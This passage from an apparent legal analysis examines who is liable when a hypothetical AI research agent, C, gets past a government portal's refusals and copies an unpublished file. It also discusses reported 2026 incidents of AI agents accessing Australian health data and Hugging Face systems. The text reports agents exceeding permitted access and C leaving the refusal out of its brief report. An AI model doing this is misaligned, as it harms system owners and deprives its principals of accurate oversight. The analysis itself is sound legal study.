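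It would not have decided *Amazon v. Perplexity* either, because Perplexity's successful argument was that its customers had accessed the site.

### Negligence and wilful blindness

Negligence does not require intention. The statistics office would have to show that the institute owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a loss the law recognises. The Restatement has a similar rule for a principal who is careless in choosing or supervising an agent. That rule is probably the easiest part of agency law to apply to software, because the court examines the principal's own conduct and does not need a theory of what the agent intended.

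The institute would look careless if it had relied on a sentence in a prompt instead of a policy engine. After the publicity about OpenAI's agents in 2026, it would also have difficulty arguing that C's behaviour was unforeseeable. The developer's tests could be evidence against it if they showed that the model often got around refusals and the developer didn't tell any customers.

Many courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, where nobody was injured and nothing was damaged. If the office spent $30,000 investigating the breach, it might therefore have trouble recovering that money through a negligence claim.

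Wilful blindness is more serious than carelessness. Under the US Supreme Court's decision in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately avoid learning of it. A manager who sees in testing that C regularly gets past refusals, and then has the logging of failed requests switched off, could meet both requirements. Negligence and recklessness are not enough, so a manager who never considered the possibility would not be wilfully blind.

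Wilful blindness can substitute for knowledge, such as knowledge that access was unauthorised. It is less clear whether it could also substitute for an intention to access the portal.

### Defective products

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, so a claimant might pursue both the company that sold a research system and the developer of the model inside it.

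The rules on evidence are particularly relevant to agents because the manufacturer usually holds the records. If claimants present enough facts to make their claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must consider the protection of trade secrets. A defendant can request evidence from the claimant in the same way.

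If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It makes the same presumption if the product violated mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure, the court presumes a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions.

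The statistics office cannot claim under these rules. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. Property and data used for professional purposes are excluded, and copying a government file is not covered. If C had instead corrupted a patient's private health diary, the patient might have a claim. The Commission proposed a separate directive with disclosure rules and presumptions for fault-based claims about AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

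### Contracts with websites and suppliers

Website owners have increasingly turned to contract law. When Amazon amended its complaint against Perplexity in September, it also blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, and showed users a message that access by unauthorised agents violated its conditions of use. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, notes that both moves rely on contract law instead of hacking law. This helps website owners because a breach of contract usually doesn't depend on the other side's state of mind.

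Reddit has used the same approach against Anthropic in a case that is still pending. In September 2026, a California judge allowed most of Reddit's claims over the collection of posts to continue, including breach of contract and interference with contract. Reddit's allegation that Anthropic carried on after learning it lacked permission was enough to sustain the interference claim at this stage.

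The statistics office would first have to show that it had a contract with somebody. Under the uniform rules on electronic transactions that most US states have adopted, software can form a contract even if no person reviewed its actions. C might therefore bind the institute by accepting the portal's terms. A notice that C did not have to accept would be a weaker basis for a contract.

Contracts between suppliers decide who finally pays. If the institute buys C's services from a data company, the contract can require the company to

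- use published sources only and stop at refusals
- keep acquisition records and hand them over within a few days of a complaint
- reimburse the institute for claims that result from a breach of these terms.

Data companies will usually want to cap that reimbursement, perhaps at a year's fees. A cap does not limit what the statistics office can claim, because the office never agreed to it. If the office recovers $30,000 from the institute and the cap is $10,000, the institute pays the other $20,000 itself.

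An outsider can also sue both the customer and the supplier from the start. MediaPost's *Reddit Can Proceed With Scraping Claims Against Perplexity, SerpApi* (2026) reports that Reddit's scraping lawsuit is continuing against both companies.

### What the records do for each side

Good records can save a careful defendant and ruin a careless one, so the parties have different reasons to want them.

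| Party | How records could help | How records could hurt |
|---|---|---|
| The institute | They show that it permitted only published sources | They show that staff saw an alert and published anyway |
| A data company that supplied C | They show that its customer demanded the unpublished figure | They show that C had got past refusals for other customers |
| The model's developer | They show that a deployer removed its safeguards | They show that it knew of the problem before release |
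| The statistics office | They connect the requests to C and prove the cost of responding | They show that the file was open to anyone and that nothing refused C |

*Amazon v. Perplexity* shows how much can depend on such evidence. The August ruling relied on the description of which computer contacted which. Constantin reports that Amazon has since accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with data from Perplexity's own servers. If proved, this allegation would affect the most important fact in the ruling.

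A court can also consider what an AI model says about itself. According to National Law Review's *Terms of Service Just Got Teeth* (2026), the judge in the Anthropic case considered Claude's statement that it did not know whether Reddit users' data had been deleted. The judge was deciding only whether Reddit had alleged enough. At trial, Anthropic could reasonably object that a model has no reliable knowledge of what its developer did with the training data.

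A defendant also may not be able to persuade an outsider with its logs. Quadri distinguishes logs meant for an operator's own use from records that a third party can verify. The KYA software is meant to produce verifiable records, but its current design assumes that the operator, who holds the log's secret key, can be trusted. The statistics office would therefore still have to trust the institute.

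Missing records usually hurt whoever has the burden of proof. Without the institute's logs, the office may be unable to show what C did, and the institute would benefit from having kept nothing. Courts can correct this by drawing conclusions against a party that destroyed evidence, and the EU directive goes further by applying a presumption against a defendant that fails to disclose it. A manufacturer might still argue that it cannot disclose logs it never created, so a duty to create logs is a useful addition to a duty to hand them over.

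### C under one company and C from a supplier

Liability also depends on whether the institute runs C itself or buys its services from another company.

| Question | The institute runs C | A data company runs C |
|---|---|---|
| Who accessed the portal? | Probably the institute | Probably the data company |
| Did anyone intend it? | Apparently not, unless an employee asked for it | The same, although a company that sells hard-to-get figures may face more suspicion |
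| Who may have been negligent? | The institute, in setting up and supervising C | The data company in running C, and the institute if it chose the company carelessly |
| Who had notice of the refusal? | The institute, if a court counts its own logs | The data company, and the institute only if a rule of agency or a warning connects them |
| Who pays in the end? | The institute, unless its contract with the developer covers the loss | Whoever the supply contract names, up to any cap |

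When the institute runs C, the office's best claim is probably negligence, if it can overcome the limit on recovering financial losses, or breach of contract, if C accepted the portal's terms. The CFAA or a similar statute fits the facts of the access better, but its intent requirement is an obstacle. Blaming the orchestrator would not help the institute, because the law would treat the orchestrator's failure to pass on the restriction as the institute's own mistake.

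When a data company runs C, the institute is in a stronger position, because someone who hires an independent contractor is normally not liable for the contractor's wrongs. Exceptions include cases where the customer ordered the wrongful act or kept control over how the contractor did the work. An institute that wrote C's instructions and could watch its searches would have more trouble using this rule than one that only ordered a number.

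Control also affects what the law treats the institute as knowing. If the data company acts on the institute's behalf and under its control, the company may be its agent in the Restatement's sense, since a company, unlike C, is a legal person. What the company knew about the refusal could then count as notice to the institute, even if C left it out of its one-line message. If the institute only bought a finished figure, the company was a seller, and its knowledge would not normally be attributed to the institute. Liability for using the figure can depend on "reason to know", so it might depend on how closely the institute directed the search.

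### Strict liability or fault

Supporters of strict liability argue that whoever runs the agents profits from them and can best prevent the harm. A victim would not have to work out what happened inside the operator's system or show which precaution was missing. Supporters of fault-based liability answer that strict liability would make an organisation pay even if it had taken every reasonable precaution, and that a small institute might give up useful research because it could not insure against a rare intrusion.

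In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand proposed that a person is negligent if they fail to take a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose an intrusion would cost the statistics office $50,000, and a policy engine that costs $2,000 a year would reduce the annual chance of an intrusion from 10% to 2%. The engine would prevent (0.10 − 0.02) × $50,000 = $4,000 of expected harm a year, which is more than it costs, so by this test the institute is negligent if it doesn't use the engine.

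Under either rule, the institute would save money by buying the engine. The remaining 2%, a loss of $1,000 a year, falls on the office under fault-based liability and on the institute under strict liability. If the research is worth only $500 a year after all its other costs, strict liability would lead the institute to stop it. That is the right result if the figures are correct, because the research does more harm than good.

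Both rules are far less effective when intrusions go unnoticed. If only one in four is discovered, the institute's expected bill without the engine falls to $1,250 a year under either rule. Buying the engine would then save it $1,000 under strict liability or $1,250 under fault-based liability, both less than the $2,000 cost. Detection therefore matters more here than which rule applies. Strict liability could make the problem worse if it gave careful organisations a reason not to look for past intrusions.

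For cases like C's, a duty of reasonable care combined with the EU directive's approach to evidence seems most promising. An organisation could defend itself by showing what it had done to limit and monitor its agents, and a court would presume carelessness if the organisation could not produce the records. Strict liability is easier to justify for serious physical harm, because the victims need compensation more urgently than someone whose table was copied.

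### Enforcement after the 2026 incidents

The 2026 incidents have led more to proposals for new laws than to penalties. In September, Prime Minister Albanese said the Australian government's inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges (Broadband Breakfast, *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister*, 2026). By November, HeadTopics said the access to Medicare data had broken no current law, and OpenAI was not expected to face consequences.

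No court has ruled on whether the access was a crime. It plausibly was not, because the Australian offence requires intention and knowledge, and OpenAI maintains that the access was unintended. The lack of a police investigation is weaker evidence, since nobody had formally reported a crime.

Hugging Face reported the attack on its systems to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company strongly believed there had been no malicious intent. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. A lack of malice would not necessarily rule out an offence or a negligence claim. If Hugging Face sued in California, AB 316 would prevent OpenAI from arguing in its defence that the agents had acted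 autonomously.

Australia is considering a separate offence of failing to prevent harm. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, citing the BBC, reports that the offence would apply to a company if a model it developed engaged in harmful activity and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would not have to show that anyone at the company wanted the intrusion. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke argued that nobody should be able to claim not to have known that "the computer was loaded".

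The reference to reasonable steps makes this fault-based liability. As described, it also targets developers, so it might not cover an institute that carelessly deployed somebody else's model. The government plans to present an AI bill to parliament in 2027, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, and a new regulator would be able to impose large penalties. HeadTopics adds that companies that report incidents promptly are expected to get some protection from those penalties. That would give them a reason to search their own logs even when nobody outside has noticed anything.
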